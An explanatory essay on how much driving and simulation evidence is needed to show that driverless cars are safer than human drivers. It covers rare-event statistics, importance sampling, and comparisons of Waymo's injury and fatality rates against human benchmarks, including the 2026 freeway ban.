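In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, US crashes killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet with no deaths can claim a rate no higher than this, with 95% confidence, after

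n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% at the same confidence would require about 96 deaths. If the cars' death rate equaled the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

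The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for the miles needed when there have been k deaths. The fleet must drive far enough that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had k or fewer deaths only 5% of the time. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events make driverless cars harder to train as well as to test. Dangerous moments are so uncommon that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They call this the curse of rarity and distinguish it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, where the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Driving has both problems, since dangerous moments are rare and a single trip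 can involve many other road users, different types of road and changing weather.

A network learns from a gradient averaged over many samples. Suppose the gradients from ordinary moments average to zero, so that they add only noise and the average depends on a critical set of moments with probability ρ. Liu and Feng prove that setting the gradients from ordinary moments to zero leaves the average unchanged and divides its variance by at least 1/ρ, provided squared gradients are as large on average in critical moments as in ordinary ones. If ρ is 10⁻⁶, the variance falls at least a millionfold. The critical set must include near misses as well as crashes, because the network also has to learn what prevents a crash.

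This theorem helps much less with testing. An ordinary mile already counts as exactly zero in an estimate of the crash rate, so there is no noise to remove, and direct sampling needs as many crashes as before.

Importance sampling could make crashes more common in simulation, but its weights multiply across decisions, as they do across the tokens of a long text. Liu and Feng say that this growth in variance has restricted most such tests to short scenes with few other vehicles. In a ten-minute drive with 30 other drivers, each making one decision per second, the other drivers make 18,000 decisions. If a tester slightly alters all of them, an average squared weight of only 1.001 per decision grows to about 65 million for the whole drive.

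### Simulating dangerous moments

The tester can avoid this growth by altering only the decisions that matter for crashes. Suppose a driver in the next lane cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities, and the tested car then crashes 1% of the time. The crash rate is 10⁻⁶ per opportunity, so direct sampling would need 10⁸ simulations for a relative error of 10%. If the simulator makes the driver cut in half the time and changes nothing else, every crash has a weight of 1/5,000, and about 20,000 simulations give the same relative error. A 2023 *Nature* paper by Feng and colleagues describes a driving simulation trained on safety-critical moments.

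*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) presents a more general method for estimating the probability that a safety measure f(X) is at or below a threshold γ when X follows the input distribution. The method searches much as Tit and colleagues did for image classifiers, using the gradient of f to move toward failures and the gradient of the log density to move back toward likely scenarios. It outperformed competing techniques in testing a formally verified system under changed conditions, designing high-precision rockets, and comparing two learned systems for autonomous navigation. Like subset simulation, it needs a measure of how close each scenario comes to failing.

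Neither approach uses concentration theorems. To apply one, a tester would need a distance between traffic scenes and a proof that the distribution of scenes has concentration of measure under that distance. Accelerated simulation relies on the fact that long uneventful stretches of driving contribute almost nothing to crashes, and that a few decisions by nearby road users largely determine whether one happens.

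A simulation built around the moments that endanger human drivers could miss many of a driverless car's failures. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu says that about 95% of driverless cars' accidents and disengagements (moments when the automation stops driving) happen in situations that are routine for people. The simulation therefore has to focus on situations that are critical for the car under test.

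### Injury crashes on city streets

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the longest record. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

The company counts every crash in which anyone was reportedly hurt, whoever was at fault. It takes the human rate from police records in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

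Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, they approached the reporting problem differently, by reading the official description of each driverless crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's rate ranged from 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix to 3% higher in Austin, but the Austin figure is based on only two crashes.

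| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The rates in the two analyses differ by a factor of about 2.5, largely because the analyses define an injury crash differently, but the reductions are almost identical. A comparison of two rates can therefore be much more reliable than either rate alone, as long as both use the same definition of failure.

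Some of the reduction comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. However, Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deployed, and its airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

Other objections concern the data. Liu told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that Waymo controls what data it releases. The later study by Teoh and colleagues partly addresses this concern, though it relies on Waymo's mileage figures. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should include how often remote staff help the cars. The crash rates were measured with this help available, so they may not apply if it becomes less available.

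### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the zero-failure formula does not apply because Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Zipper reports two in their first 127 million miles, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Both must still count because the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault.

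Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated a higher death rate for driverless cars than for average American drivers, who have about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. His calculation used only two deaths, too few to support this conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes rates far below and far above the human one.

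The calculation also compares the number of Waymo cars involved in fatal crashes with the number of deaths per mile driven by humans. When two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, national statistics record one death, but two cars were in a fatal crash. The comparison therefore makes Waymo look worse than it is.

Teoh and colleagues provide a better benchmark. In the areas and years they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The table gives the mileage needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet does better than each benchmark.

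| Failures so far | Miles needed, 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed, 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. It does report 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones, so at most about three were fatal, although the count may omit some crashes for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. Human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, and three or fewer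 about 15% of the time. A count of two or three would therefore suggest, but not establish, that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers.

The same three crashes are strong evidence about serious injuries and deaths combined. The upper end of the 95% interval for a count of three is about 8.8, far below 58, so the comparison with human drivers is clear even though the rate itself remains uncertain by a factor of several. The record contains about 180 injury crashes of any severity, enough to estimate their rate to within about 15% and to check a simulation's estimate of it. A simulated death rate has no comparable check yet.

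Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a clear comparison of deaths between driverless cars and human drivers would take about 2 billion miles of driving. Waymo has simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This test cannot include deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because it starts from crashes that human drivers had.

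### Freeways, school buses and power cuts

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once earlier that year.

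The 82% reduction could not have revealed this problem, because the comparison covers only surface streets and counts only injuries. A car that enters a closed lane without hurting anyone does not count as a failure. Even an average that included freeways and counted these incursions could have hidden the problem. Suppose that one freeway mile in 1,000 passes an active work zone and the car wrongly enters 1% of those zones. The car then makes 10 incursions per million freeway miles. If freeways make up 1% of all miles driven, the fleet's average is only one incursion per 10 million miles. Raising the freeway share to half would multiply that average by 50, even if the car did not change.

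The earlier limit applies only if no input becomes more than K times as probable. It does not apply here because freeway miles have probability zero in a record confined to surface streets.

The failure set can change as well. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses. Cummings suggested that a faulty update might be responsible, and Zipper reports that Waymo did not directly address this. Failures can also happen together. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco that month, many Waymo cars stopped in the road at once. Ordinary confidence intervals treat failures as independent, so they understate the uncertainty when one event can affect a whole fleet.

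Koopman argues that companies should restart the mileage count after each major software update. If a new version drove 20 million miles at the rates Waymo reports, it would have about 13 injury crashes where human drivers would have 75, which is a clear difference. But human drivers would be involved in only about 0.4 fatal crashes over that distance, so a version with none could still be deadlier than human drivers.
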